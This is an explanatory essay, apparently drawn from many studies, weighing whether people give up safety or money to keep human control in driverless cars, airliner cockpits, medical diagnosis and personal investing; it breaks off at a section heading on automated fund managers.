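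An 82% reduction leaves 18% of the human rate, which makes the cars about 5.6 times as safe by this measure. That is above the level Liu and colleagues estimated people would tolerate, four to five times as safe, and far below the hundredfold improvement that half of their respondents hoped for. The comparison is rough because the respondents judged traffic risk in general, while Waymo measures injury crashes on its own routes.

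Waymo counts every crash its cars were involved in, whoever was at fault. It says its human benchmark is the average crash rate on surface streets in the areas where it operates, so the result doesn't carry over to motorways or snowy country roads. The average also includes drunk, tired and reckless drivers, so a careful driver does better than average. But to match the cars, a careful driver would need to have fewer than a fifth as many injury crashes as the average driver. Some people may manage this, but far fewer than the number who believe they are good drivers.

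Newer equipment explains very little of the gap between Waymo's cars and human drivers. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a comparison of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than the overall driving population, and 90% fewer than human drivers of recent cars with modern assistance systems.

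The record covers only Waymo, which also supplies much of the analysis. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) notes that such studies can include only operators that publish their mileage. Someone who distrusts another company's self-driving car can't use Waymo's numbers to determine whether that car is safe.

Crash rates per mile also don't show how total crashes would change. The Autopian gives the example of self-driving cars that are 20% safer but lead to 30% more driving, which would raise total crashes by 4%, since 0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04. If the cars cut the crash rate by 82%, driving would have to rise to more than five times its current level to cancel the benefit.

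Driverless cars' crash record has not made the public more confident in them. Gallup found that Americans have less confidence in the cars' safety than they did in 2018 and are no more willing to own one, though they expect them to become common sooner. The AAA Foundation suspects that news coverage contributes, including reports of robotaxis passing stopped school buses and driving through police scenes. Crash statistics leave out such behaviour unless it ends in a crash, so people can worry about it without ignoring the evidence. But Waymo's cars do not injure more people than average drivers would on the same streets, so anyone who wants human control there because they expect fewer injuries is mistaken.

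### Riding, switching off and taking over

Meanwhile, more people are riding. Waymo's weekly rides rose from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, according to eWeek. In the four areas where it has driven longest, its total driverless mileage grew from 170.7 million miles at the end of 2025 to about 263 million six months later. Some of those miles were driven empty between passengers, but Waymo needs customers to grow that much.

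This is consistent with the surveys, because 5% of American adults is around 13 million people, enough to fill many taxis. But it shows that many people who want an override will ride without one. Past riders in the 2026 survey wanted to be able to take over as much as anyone did, and most had presumably ridden in cars where they couldn't, although some may have had a safety driver in the front seat.

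Taxi rides can't show how attached people are to driving, since passengers don't drive in any taxi. A better test would be whether drivers buy a car without a steering wheel. Tesla's Cybercab has no human controls, but passengers may avoid it for reasons other than wanting to drive. Fortune (2026) doubted whether Elon Musk was the right person to persuade people to get into such cars, citing a poll in which nearly six in ten Americans viewed him unfavourably.

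Drivers of Level 2 cars choose every day whether to use the driving assistance, and the AAA Foundation cites several studies in which they frequently switched it off or stopped using it. Unlike answering a survey, this choice leaves them with more work, because they have to steer themselves. Possible reasons include distrust, perceived risk, driving style and systems that are awkward to use.

A Level 2 system requires its driver to take over whenever it handles a situation badly, so a count of takeovers would include both necessary corrections and takeovers by drivers who just prefer to drive. Knowing when takeovers happen would help separate the two. Taking over just before roadworks suggests a safety reason, whereas switching the system off on an empty, well-marked road suggests that the driver enjoys driving or finds the system annoying. Other drivers rely on the system too much and do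 other things while the car steers, although they are still responsible for controlling it.

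## Why do airliners still have two pilots?

EU rules require two pilots on commercial flights in any jet, and in any aircraft with more than nine passenger seats. In cruise the autopilot normally flies the plane, while the pilots supervise it as humans on the loop and also monitor each other. Manufacturers have proposed doing without the second pilot for part of the flight, and perhaps eventually for all of it. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a study of whether this would be as safe as flying with two.

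### One pilot in cruise, or one for the whole flight

Under "extended minimum-crew operations", or eMCO, an airliner would still carry two pilots, but one could sleep during cruise while the other sat alone at the controls. In the study's experiments, the solo period lasted 150 minutes. Under EASA's guidance, one pilot can already take a shorter "controlled rest" of up to 45 minutes, followed by 20 minutes to wake up fully before taking control again. Long-haul flights often carry extra pilots so that the crew can take turns resting, and eMCO is meant to reduce the number of pilots needed.

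Single-pilot operations would go further, with only one pilot on board from take-off to landing. Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck (2025), in *Report on the Preliminary Safety Risk Identification for SiPOs*, describe several versions. Automation could do the second pilot's work, another member of staff on board could act as a backup, or an operator on the ground could monitor several flights and help any that ran into trouble. They conclude that the aircraft would in practice have to be able to fly itself, in case its only pilot collapsed. The pilot would then mostly monitor the flight and make decisions in situations that nobody had foreseen.

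EASA's contractors reviewed earlier research, consulted manufacturers, held workshops, surveyed European pilots and ran two simulator experiments. They studied sleep, fatigue and boredom in an Airbus A320 simulator, and normal flight and emergencies in an A350 simulator. In their June 2025 *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, Rutten, Zon and Roelen concluded that eMCO could not currently be shown to be as safe as flying with two pilots at the controls. EASA agrees, but limits the conclusion to current cockpit designs. For flights with only one pilot on board, the contractors listed significant problems that would have to be solved first.

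### What the second pilot adds

One problem is incapacitation. A pilot who falls ill may not notice it, but a colleague in the next seat often will. In a 1971 experiment that simulated subtle incapacitation, colleagues took an average of 90 seconds to spot it. Flight attendants could check on the pilot every 15 minutes instead, but a problem that began at a random moment would go unseen for an average of seven and a half minutes, even if the attendant recognised it at the next check. The contractors found no single instrument that detects every kind of incapacitation.

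Rutten and colleagues report that in American records from the 1980s, charter and other on-demand flights had 32 cases of pilot incapacitation and 32 deaths, with all of the deaths on flights with a single pilot. Scheduled airlines had 51 cases, and each time the other pilot recovered the aircraft safely. This is strong evidence for having a second pilot on board, but it is less relevant to eMCO, where the second pilot is asleep nearby. Also, the small planes of the 1980s could not choose an airport and land themselves, as some can today.

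Fatigue is much more common than sudden illness. In the A320 simulator, 80% of crews reported high fatigue while one pilot was flying alone, and several pilots thought they had briefly nodded off. The 4,161 pilots who answered questions about incapacitation in the contractors' survey had noticed a subtle case in a colleague about twice per 1,000 flight hours, or roughly once in 50 ten-hour flights. The survey didn't define "subtle", so the figure probably includes a lot of ordinary tiredness.

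Waking the other pilot doesn't immediately restore a full crew. Sleep inertia, the grogginess after waking, can last up to 35 minutes, and people judge their own recovery poorly. If the cabin suddenly loses pressure at 35,000 feet, the sleeping pilot may have only 15 seconds to wake up and put on an oxygen mask. But in the simulator, crews handled an engine fire as well after an interrupted rest as they did without one. The test was fairly mild, since the resting pilot was already awake and back in the cockpit when the fire started. Crews still said they had trouble working as a team again. Many also struggled with the rule that kept a newly woken pilot out of decisions, especially if that pilot was the captain.

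A pilot flying alone also has nobody to check their decisions. During a simulated medical emergency, one pilot chose the wrong airport to divert to, and the crew corrected the mistake only after the other pilot returned. Software can check some predictable tasks, but Rutten and colleagues found no replacement for the full range of checks that pilots make on each other.

The last problem is that a pilot flying alone may need the toilet. Healthy pilots go a little more than two hours between visits on average, which is less than the 150 minutes they would spend alone. A pilot who couldn't wait would have to leave a half-awake colleague in charge.

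### Not shown to be as safe, or shown to be less safe?

The study does not show that eMCO would cause more accidents. The manufacturers had not given the contractors details of the equipment they plan to install, so nobody could test whether it makes up for the missing pilot. The experiments also involved few crews, and a small experiment can miss a danger that no airline would accept. For example, if 14% of crews would make a serious mistake when handling a fire, a group of 20 crews would still have about a 5% chance of making none (0.86^20 ≈ 0.05).

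In current cockpits, though, there are good reasons to expect eMCO to be less safe. It removes checks that catch mistakes and delays the discovery of an ill or sleeping pilot, and nothing yet makes up for either. Whether it would also be less safe in a future cockpit is unknown. EASA wants to try out new equipment with two pilots first, and to consider smaller crews only if experience shows a safety benefit. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the agency was also moving toward specific requirements for AI, including in the cockpit.

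American regulators once put the burden of proof on opponents of single-pilot flying. In 1984, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) first let pilots fly certain two-pilot Cessna business jets alone, partly because no data specifically showed a loss of safety, according to its *Notice of Policy Change and Rescission of Single-Pilot Training Exemptions* (2026). It kept granting exemptions for over forty years, then announced in September 2026 that it would end them because of safety concerns and widespread non-compliance.

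According to the summary accompanying *FAA Pulls Citation Single-Pilot Authorization* (Godlewski, 2026), single-pilot Citation jets have twice the accident rate of those with two pilots. The summary also describes improper training and falsified records, and reports that the FAA denied or rescinded the exemptions of 13 of 14 training providers, so poor training may explain some of the difference. Operators' groups have asked the FAA to release its data, according to *Legacy Citations Lose Single-Pilot Exemptions* (Ryan, 2026). *Bedford Open to New Citation Single-Pilot Path* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the FAA's head, Bryan Bedford, has since said that more training and changes to the aircraft could justify considering a new arrangement.

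Regulators can reach different decisions from the same lack of data. The FAA allowed flights with one pilot because there was no evidence of harm, while EASA kept two because there was no proof that one was equally safe.

### Manufacturers and unions

Manufacturers argue that cockpits already have enough automation for one pilot to manage long periods of cruise, if airlines add new procedures and training. In a 2022 presentation, Airbus listed design aims that included managing drowsiness and incapacitation, reducing workload and errors, and allowing a safe toilet break. EASA's contractors identified much the same problems, so the two sides seem to disagree more about how soon a machine could do the second pilot's job than about what that job is.

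Pilots' unions want to keep the rule. In December 2026 the International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF) joined a campaign led by two pilots' associations to keep at least two pilots on the flight deck. The campaigners say in ITF's *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight* that two pilots check each other's work, share the load in an emergency and can take over from each other. EASA's study supports all three claims.

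The unions also have jobs to protect. ITF's *Safety Starts With 2* describes smaller crews as "the leading edge of automation-driven de-staffing across aviation". Concern for jobs may explain why the unions' demand goes further than their safety argument, though that argument could still be right. EASA leaves open the possibility of a single pilot once a machine does the other's work equally well, while the unions demand two pilots at every stage of every flight. Alternatively, the unions may not expect a machine ever to be good enough.

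The threat to jobs depends partly on rules about working hours. Rutten and colleagues assumed that regulators would not extend pilots' duty periods for eMCO. They therefore expected no economic benefit, since airlines would still have to pay for new equipment and training.

A second pilot is also less of a safeguard if both are exhausted. In October 2026 the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, published a survey of about 7,200 of them. Nearly 77% reported having microsleeps (brief, involuntary sleep) in the cockpit in the previous four weeks (Walsh, 2026, *Survey Finds Widespread Fatigue Among European Airline Pilots*). Fatigue is a reason not to leave one pilot alone, but it is also a reason to schedule more sleep. eMCO would give pilots more opportunities to rest, though the contractors couldn't say whether it would leave them less tired.

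### What pilots want from automation

Wanting a colleague in the cockpit is different from wanting to do the flying. In *Pilot Opinions on High Level Flight Deck Automation Issues*, a survey for NASA, Tenney, Rogers and Pew (1995) asked 132 pilots at US airlines about wanting to do the flying. The pilots flew the most automated airliners of the time. They liked automation and wanted more of it, but nearly all expected pilots to remain responsible for flying the aircraft.

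They also compared flying unassisted, sharing the work with automation and leaving it all to automation. On a five-point scale, they rated the benefits of shared and full automation equally, at 3.79, and those of flying unassisted at 2.68. They had more concerns about full automation than about sharing, including complacency and the loss of flying skills. Yet they didn't expect full automation to be less safe overall, rating its potential to increase safety at 3.90 and that of sharing at 3.82.

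The biggest difference was in staying involved, for which pilots rated sharing at 4.14 and full automation at 3.15. This could reflect attachment to control, but they may also think that staying involved helps them cope when the automation fails.

Their wishes also varied by task. They wanted more help with pre-flight preparation, communication and busy periods, but for climb, cruise, descent and landing they would ideally have used less automation than their aircraft already offered.

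People who had ridden in a self-driving car were far more comfortable with the cars than people who hadn't. Experience with automation seems to affect pilots' attitudes less. *Rethinking Pilot Attitudes toward Automation*, an undated draft from the cognitive scientist Edwin Hutchins's research group, describes interviews with pilots who were about to train on the Airbus A320. Those who had already flown automated aircraft expressed the same sorts of concerns as those who never had. The researchers think both groups were drawing on beliefs shared across the profession.

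To test this, they used the interviews to predict whether 562 pilots at another airline would cluster around one view or split into two camps on questions in a survey. They were right for nine of the ten questions on which they made a prediction. The predictions were loose, and some of the splits were slight. Still, the result is a reason to be careful with surveys such as NASA's, because pilots may be repeating what pilots generally say. The researchers recommend watching pilots at work to learn how they actually use automation.

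### Who flies by hand, and why

Many pilots say they fly by hand to keep their skills. Flying a given approach manually may be no safer than using the autopilot, or even slightly less safe, but the practice may help on a later flight when the autopilot fails. The rule for keeping control would have to include those later flights in the expected outcome. Pilots therefore need regular practice, which they could get in good weather or partly in a simulator, but they don't need to fly every approach by hand.

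Rutten and colleagues note that researchers have long worried about pilots' fading manual skills. Single-pilot operations would make this problem worse, because they would probably need more automation, which would give the only pilot on board less practice.

Pilots also fly by hand for reasons other than keeping up their skills. Petitt (2019), in *Safety Culture, Training, Understanding, Aviation Passion*, gathered 7,492 survey responses from pilots around the world. Understanding of the aircraft's systems had the greatest influence on whether pilots chose to fly by hand, followed by passion for aviation. The influence of passion looks like attachment to control, while that of understanding suggests that pilots take over when they feel able to. Surprisingly, training tended to discourage hand flying.

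Petitt relied on pilots' own reports and recruited some of the pilots through social media and an aviation blog, which probably attracted enthusiasts. Neither Petitt's survey nor the interviews tested anyone's flying, so they show that pilots think practice is important, but not how quickly skills fade without it.

### Should the pilot be able to overrule the computer?

Pilots can also lose control to a computer that blocks their commands. In the 1990s, the Airbus A320 had limits that its pilots could not override, which kept the aircraft within a safe range of speeds and angles. The Boeing 747-400 warned its pilots when they approached such limits but did not stop them from exceeding them.

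In October 2008 a Qantas Airbus A330 was cruising off Western Australia when a faulty unit sent the flight computers false readings of the wing's angle to the air. The computers reacted as if the plane were close to stalling and pushed the nose down. The captain pulled back on the stick, but at first this had no effect. Australian investigators found that at least 110 of the 303 passengers were injured.

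Four months later, the captain of a Colgan Air turboprop near Buffalo, New York, responded to a stall warning by pulling the nose up when he should have lowered it. The aircraft had a device that pushes the control column forward to prevent a stall, but the captain overpowered it. The crash killed all 49 people on board and one on the ground.

A firm limit might have saved the Colgan flight, and an immediate override would have helped the Qantas captain. Two accidents aren't enough to show which design is safer overall. That depends on how often pilots wrongly overrule the computer, how often the computer wrongly overrules them, and how bad the results are in each case.

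Pilots' preferences don't settle the question either. In the NASA survey, Airbus pilots tended to prefer limits that block dangerous commands, while Boeing and Douglas pilots tended to prefer warnings alone. Tenney and colleagues point out that each group's answers matched the features of the aircraft it flew.

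## Would patients give up accuracy to keep a doctor in charge?

Patients mostly want a doctor to be in control, whereas drivers and pilots who insist on control usually want it for themselves. Patients' preference therefore can't come from enjoying the task or wanting to stay good at it. They may think doctors are safer, or want someone who will answer for a mistake. Some may just prefer to have a person decide, which resembles attachment to control even though someone else has it.

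### A clinician in the room

In *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026) measured how much patients value a clinician's presence compared with an AI's accuracy. They used a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between options whose features vary at random. Their 3,000 American participants imagined going to a medical facility with a rash that might be dry skin, psoriasis or scabies. In the scenario, a booth photographs the rash and an AI makes an initial diagnosis. Each participant chose the visit they preferred from each of six pairs. Every visit cost the same and involved AI.

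The features varied independently, so the researchers could estimate how much each one changed the chance that participants would pick a visit, averaged over the others.

| Feature of the visit | Compared with | Change in chance of being picked (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| AI better than a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | +32.5 |
| AI as good as a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | +24.8 |
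| AI as good as a general practitioner | AI worse than a general practitioner | +19.1 |
| Clinician present | No clinician | +18.4 |
| AI trained on representative data | No information about the data | +11.9 |
| Approval by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | No approval | +11.1 |
| Certification by the Mayo Clinic | No certification | +11.1 |
| Certification by the local hospital | No certification | +7.8 |

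Bracic and colleagues' averages allow a rough comparison of particular combinations, though the study did not compare these directly. An AI as good as a general practitioner, with a clinician present, scores 19.1 + 18.4 = 37.5 points, while an AI better than a specialist scores 32.5 on its own. So the average participant would apparently accept the less accurate AI to have a clinician there. The option with a clinician still scores higher even if all three estimates are at the least favourable ends of their 95% confidence intervals.

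Participants would give up only so much accuracy. An AI worse than a general practitioner scores only 18.4 points with a clinician present, far below the best AI alone. FDA approval would also put the best AI alone back ahead of the unapproved AI with a clinician, by 43.6 points to 37.5.

Adding the averages assumes that a clinician is worth the same however good the AI is, but someone who wants a clinician to catch mistakes should care less about having one as the AI improves. Suppose a clinician adds 34 points beside the worst AI, 20 beside one at general-practitioner level, 13.6 beside one at specialist level and 6 beside the best. These invented figures still average 18.4, but the best AI alone now scores slightly higher than a clinician with the general-practitioner-level AI. The clinician option would score higher only if the figures for those two AIs, here 20 and 6, averaged more than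 13.4, the gap between the AIs' scores.

Even if the sum is right, it doesn't measure only the wish for a human to make the decision. The accuracy ratings described only the AI, so participants could reasonably expect a clinician to make the diagnosis more accurate. The description also didn't specify who would make the final decision, and some participants may have wanted a clinician to examine the rash in person or answer questions. A better test would tell participants how accurate the whole visit would be with and without a clinician.

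Bracic and colleagues warn that a strong preference for a clinician limits how far AI can extend care to places that lack clinicians. In those places, the alternative to an AI alone may be a long wait or no diagnosis at all, options the experiment did not offer.

### Equal accuracy, but the doctor decides

Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025), in *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients*, came closer to that test. In 2023 they surveyed 13,806 patients at 74 hospitals in 43 countries, and asked who should make a diagnosis if an AI were about as accurate as doctors. Most (72.9%) wanted the AI and doctors to work together, with doctors making the final decision. Another 13.6% wanted the two to have equal authority, and 6.6% wanted doctors to work alone. Only 2.5% wanted the two to work together with the AI making the final decision, and 4.4%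 wanted the AI to work alone.

Patients might want a doctor and an AI to work together for safety, since each may catch the other's mistakes. But if both are equally accurate, safety doesn't easily explain why 29 times as many patients wanted the physician to make the final decision as wanted the AI to. Some may have doubted that the AI was as accurate. The others presumably cared about something besides accuracy.

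General distrust of AI doesn't explain the result either. In the same survey, 42.9% said they would trust a highly accurate AI to make a vital decision for them. Even allowing for skipped questions, at least 2,000 of the patients who said this must also have wanted a physician to decide when accuracy was equal. 71.4% preferred hospitals and practices that use AI.

That question didn't require anyone to give up accuracy. Another question did, but in return for an explanation. About 70% preferred an accurate AI whose reasoning they could follow to a more accurate one whose reasoning they couldn't. The question didn't say how much more accurate the second AI was, and a patient might give up one percentage point for an explanation but not ten. Patients may want explanations for accountability, or for safety, because a doctor can check reasoning more easily than a bare answer.

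Hospital staff handed out the questionnaires and displayed them in waiting rooms, so the percentages don't represent all patients in these countries. Attitudes varied with patients' health and knowledge of AI.

American adults seemed much warier in a survey by Kirchberger (2026), in *Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education*. In November 2025, 524 members of an online panel chose the approach they would trust most for a complex diagnosis:

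- 62.8% chose a doctor relying only on their own expertise.
- 26.7% chose a doctor who makes a diagnosis first and then uses AI to confirm it.
- 7.8% chose an AI that makes a diagnosis first, with a doctor reviewing it.

The wording of Kirchberger's question may account for much of the difference from the hospital survey. Kirchberger asked about a complex case and gave no information about accuracy, so respondents could assume the AI was worse.

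The doctor makes the final decision in all three options, so a wish for a human to decide can't explain why people preferred one to another. Fear that the AI will sway the doctor might explain it. In the same survey, 81.1% were very or extremely concerned that future doctors would rely on AI without questioning its results. This concern about automation bias gives patients a safety reason to want the doctor to form an opinion first.

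Telling patients that an AI is more accurate persuades some of them to choose it. In *Diverse patients’ attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence (AI) in diagnosis*, Robertson, Woods and colleagues (2023) asked Americans to choose between a human doctor and an AI clinic, and 52.9% chose the doctor. The odds of choosing the AI were 48% higher when, in the scenario, their own doctor told them that studies had proved it more accurate than specialists. That would raise the chance of choosing the AI from 50% to about 60% for someone otherwise equally likely to choose either. Many people still chose the doctor after hearing this, though some may not have believed it.

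Patients seem to mind AI most when it takes over the decision. The Chinese survey experiment *More AI, Less Care-Seeking* (2026) varied how much of a family doctor's work an AI did. People's willingness to seek care was fairly stable at low levels of AI involvement, then fell sharply once the AI became the main decision-maker. Presenting the AI as a specifically medical model made the drop smaller.

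### Feeling like an exception

*Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge, 2019) offers the best-known explanation for this resistance. In its studies, people were less likely to use health care from an AI than from a human, and would pay less for it. The paper attributes this to "uniqueness neglect", the concern that an AI is less able than a human to account for a patient's particular characteristics and circumstances.

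Several of their results fit this explanation. People who considered themselves more unique resisted AI more. Resistance disappeared when the care was for somebody else, when the researchers described the care as personalised, or when the AI only supported a human provider's decision.

Uniqueness neglect is a belief about outcomes, so it belongs with the safety reasons. Suppose an AI and a doctor are both right in 90% of cases. A patient believes that the doctor does equally well with everyone, but that the AI is right in 95% of typical cases and only 50% of unusual ones. If she thinks her case is unusual, she should choose the doctor, even though she accepts that the two are equally accurate on average.

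She may be wrong to think her case is unusual. People resisted AI for themselves but not for others, so many probably overestimate how exceptional their own case is, much as drivers overestimate their skill. But the concern is sometimes justified. Bracic and colleagues point to evidence that accuracy in diagnosing skin conditions differs between skin tones. The review *Healthcare professionals’ perspectives on artificial intelligence in patient care* (2025) found that clinicians also fear AI will mishandle complex cases and rare exceptions.

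Other research casts doubt on how general this explanation is. Frank, Elbæk and colleagues (2021), in *Drivers and social implications of Artificial Intelligence adoption in healthcare*, surveyed two representative European samples during the COVID-19 pandemic and found that about one in ten people would have used an AI physician instead of a human one. Mistrust of doctors and fear that human doctors would neglect their uniqueness helped predict who these people were, but fear that AI would neglect it did not.

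*Investigating Patient Trust and Intention to Act in AI-Supported Clinical Decisions* (2026) found that concerns about individual needs and autonomy were more common in comments about doctors (11%) than in comments about AI (6%). One participant, writing about software that calculates medical risks, welcomed the help but added that "in the end, I want to decide". Patients like this one might object to a doctor having the final say as much as they would to an AI having it.

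Adding a doctor also doesn't reliably remove resistance to AI. According to *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* (2026), some experiments found that patients accepted decisions by a doctor with AI as readily as decisions by a doctor alone. In others, doctors who disclosed that they used AI seemed less competent, empathetic or trustworthy.

In *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute in a compensatory decision process*, a reply to a commentary on their work, Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2020) wrote that patients weigh their resistance against other considerations. If so, a large enough advantage in accuracy can outweigh it, as in the rash experiment.

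### Someone to answer for mistakes

Patients may also want a doctor in charge so that someone is accountable. *Endoscopist and Patients' Values and Preferences on Artificial Intelligence in Endoscopy* (Ahmad, de Groof and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 survey of 1,237 people on six continents about AI that helps doctors interpret images from inside the gut. About a quarter had undergone an endoscopy. Three-quarters supported this use of AI, and 92.3% agreed that the physician should always remain responsible for the decision.

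Doubts about the AI's accuracy can't fully explain that majority. Of the 344 respondents who believed an AI could diagnose better than an experienced endoscopist, at least 249, or 72%, must also have wanted the physician to remain responsible. "Responsible" can mean making the decision or answering for it, and many people probably want the same doctor to do both.

When asked who should be liable if a doctor using AI makes an error, 45.3% of these respondents chose the endoscopist, 31.6% the hospital and 18% the AI's manufacturer. In a separate survey of 476 endoscopists, 56.3% chose the endoscopist. Doctors who expect to be blamed for an AI's mistakes have good reason to insist on the power to overrule it.

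### Letting a pump decide

Many people with type 1 diabetes give a machine far more freedom. In automated insulin delivery, a sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes, and an algorithm adjusts the insulin that a pump delivers. The patient is a human on the loop, though the system also works while they sleep. Control is usually still shared, because most systems rely on the patient to enter the carbohydrates in a meal.

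Patients accept an algorithm that adjusts their insulin even though too much insulin can kill. One difference from diagnosis is that no doctor is available to adjust the dose every few minutes. Without the algorithm, patients have to do much of this work themselves, day and night. Many of them may well place a negative value on control for its own sake.

The pump also gives patients less cause to feel overlooked, because it responds to their own glucose readings. They can see within hours whether it is working, whereas someone with a rash may never learn whether the AI was right. But people who use these systems have chosen them, so their behaviour doesn't show what other patients would accept.

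### What doctors want to keep

Doctors are willing to hand over a good deal of work to AI, but most want to keep the final decision. In *Receptiveness of physicians towards artificial intelligence-driven drug prescription*, Zhang, Qi and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,708 physicians in China, 78% of whom expected to be ready within five years to use AI that prescribes drugs. But when made to choose, 65.8% said it mattered more that a medical AI leaves their autonomy intact than that it performs as promised.

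This looks like unusually direct evidence of attachment to control. But the physicians answered without being told how much effectiveness they would lose by choosing autonomy. Some may also have chosen autonomy for safety, because they expected to catch the AI's errors.

Zhang and colleagues propose an arrangement that would preserve this autonomy, in which the AI fills in a prescription and the physician submits, changes or rejects it. This keeps a human in the loop, but approving takes a single click, and whether physician approval makes care safer depends on how well they check each prescription. The physicians preferred to start with fairly routine uses. About 74% suggested using the AI where standard treatment guidelines exist, and 55% suggested using it to decide whether to continue a current treatment. Only 11% thought it would be useful for covering staff shortages.

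American doctors also want a say in which tools they use. The American Medical Association surveyed 1,692 physicians in early 2026 for its *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence*, and 72% said they already used AI in their practice. For decisions about adopting AI, 55% wanted to be consulted and 30% wanted to be responsible. About 70% thought handing some clinical tasks to AI could improve doctors' wellbeing and reduce burnout. Their top priority for regulation was clear rules on liability.

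These doctors were less comfortable with patients using AI without them. Nearly half would rarely or never want patients to use it to interpret pathology results (49%) or radiology reports and images (46%), though most were happy for patients to ask it about medicines. They may fear that patients will misread the answers. But some doctors are also paid largely to interpret results, so like the pilots' unions, they have an interest in the outcome as well as a safety argument.

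The journalist Caitlin Owens reports in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) that the AMA published a framework in August 2026 in which it insists that doctors remain central to patient care. Earlier that summer, the AMA's chief executive had responded to a pilot of autonomous prescribing in Utah by calling for technologies that are "safe, effective and subject to meaningful oversight" (AMA, *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts*, 2026).

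In interviews, clinicians distinguish between tedious work and judgement. An AI expert quoted in *Bridging perspectives* (2026) said radiologists would like a tool to measure tumours by itself, because the job is hard and slow. Two clinicians in that study could accept full automation in some circumstances, while two others insisted on making the final decision themselves. Most of the trainee general practitioners in the German study *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning* (2026) likewise said that physicians remained responsible for decisions. But three of them acknowledged a case in which an AI's answer had come close to strongly influencing them.

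## What does hands-on control cost investors?

Investors can measure the effect of keeping control more easily than patients can. Anyone who picks their own shares can compare their returns with those of an index fund, which holds the shares in a market index, over the same years. The difference shows how much they gained or lost by managing the money themselves, but not why they wanted to.

### Holding shares and trading them

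*Trading Is Hazardous to Your Wealth* (Barber and Odean, 2000) covers 66,465 households that held shares through a large American discount broker between 1991 and 1996. These customers managed their shares without a full-service broker's advice. The average household earned 16.4% a year after costs, while the market returned 17.9%.

Barber and Odean then sorted the households into fifths by how much they traded. In an average month, the least active fifth replaced about 0.2% of their shares and the most active replaced 21%. Before costs, every group earned between 18.5% and 18.7% a year. After costs, the least active earned 18.5% and the most active 11.4%. Buying a share and selling it again cost about 4% of its value on average, and most of that was commission.

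These losses came from trading, so investors can make every decision themselves and lose very little if they seldom trade. The least active fifth also chose their own shares, and they did slightly better than the market, partly because they preferred smaller companies, which did well in those years.

To isolate the effect of trading, Barber and Odean calculated what each household would have earned if it had kept the shares it held at the start of each year. The average household would have earned about two percentage points more a year, and the most active fifth about seven more. *Boys will be Boys* (Barber and Odean, 2001), a later study of more than 35,000 households, found that trading lowered men's returns by 2.65 percentage points a year and women's by 1.72.

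Many brokers have since dropped commissions, so the same trades would cost less today. But about a quarter of the average household's loss, roughly 0.6 percentage points a year, came from switching to shares that did worse than the ones it already had, rather than from trading costs. Free trading may also lead people to trade more.

### Overconfidence, enjoyment or attachment?

Barber and Odean mainly blame overconfidence. They think investors overestimate the value of their information and so trade when they shouldn't. Under the rule for keeping control, the loss would then count as the result of a mistaken belief about outcomes. Frequent traders didn't earn enough before costs to cover their trading costs, as they should have if they had better information. Taxes don't explain the trading either. Households replaced about 68% of their shares a year even in retirement accounts, where selling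 at a loss brings no immediate tax benefit.

The evidence against enjoyment as an explanation for trading is weaker. The 2,333 households with at least half of their net worth in shares at this broker traded about as much as everyone else and did about as badly. That makes it unlikely that investors were just trading with a small part of their savings set aside for fun, as others do for a casino, but someone can also enjoy managing their life savings. Barber and Odean accept that many investors may be both overconfident and fond of trading, but they doubt that people trade purely for fun while expecting to lose money.

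Attachment to control also fits the records. It would explain why people managed their own portfolios when an index fund was available, but it less easily explains why they traded so often. The broker's records can't show how much each motive contributed. Economists later found that formal models of fully rational investors, and of several kinds of overconfident ones, could not reproduce the figures.

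An investor's own results may not show them whether hands-on control costs them money. After costs, 43% of households beat the market, and a quarter beat it by more than six percentage points a year. Some of this was surely luck, but a household that beat the market has an obvious reason to think that control pays.

### Twenty years of a two-point gap

The investor in the earlier example lost two percentage points a year by managing the money alone instead of using an automated adviser. Trading cost the average household in Barber and Odean's study about the same. If returns stay constant, $10,000 grows as follows.

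| How the investor manages the money | Yearly return | Value after 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| With the adviser | 6% | $32,071 |
| Alone, as the investor expects | 5% | $26,533 |
| Alone, in fact | 4% | $21,911 |

Control costs this investor $10,000 × (1.06^20 − 1.04^20) = $10,160, nearly a third of what the adviser would have produced. The investor accepted $5,538 of that and lost the other $4,622 by overestimating their own returns.

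Investors may misjudge even the part of the cost they accept. It amounts to 17% of the final sum, whereas people in one laboratory experiment would pay 5% of a lottery's value to choose for themselves. Someone willing to give up "one percent a year" might not agree to give up a sixth of their retirement savings.

### Who gains from an automated adviser?

An automated adviser, or robo-adviser, is software that chooses investments to suit a client and can often make the trades. How much it helps depends on what the client would have done without it. D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi (2019), in *The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-Advising*, studied one that built portfolios around investors' existing holdings and preferences. Investors who had held too few different stocks came to hold more, and their portfolios became less volatile and earned better returns.

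In their 2018 working paper, D'Acunto and colleagues found these gains among people who had held fewer than five stocks. Investors who were already well diversified had much less to gain and ended up holding fewer stocks. If such clients pay more in fees than they gain from the software, keeping control is the better financial choice.

In Barber and Odean's sample, the average household held 4.3 stocks and the median household held fewer than three. If the result carries over to a different broker and period, most of these households would have been in the group that gained.

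The people who adopted the adviser traded more than non-adopters and had more money invested. According to D'Acunto and colleagues, they also logged in to their accounts more often after adopting it. The software reduced habits such as chasing trends, or selling winning shares while holding on to losing ones, but didn't eliminate them. Many adopters seem to have used the software as an aid while still making some decisions themselves. Because they chose when to adopt it, some may have been about to diversify anyway.

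### Are people averse to automated fund managers?

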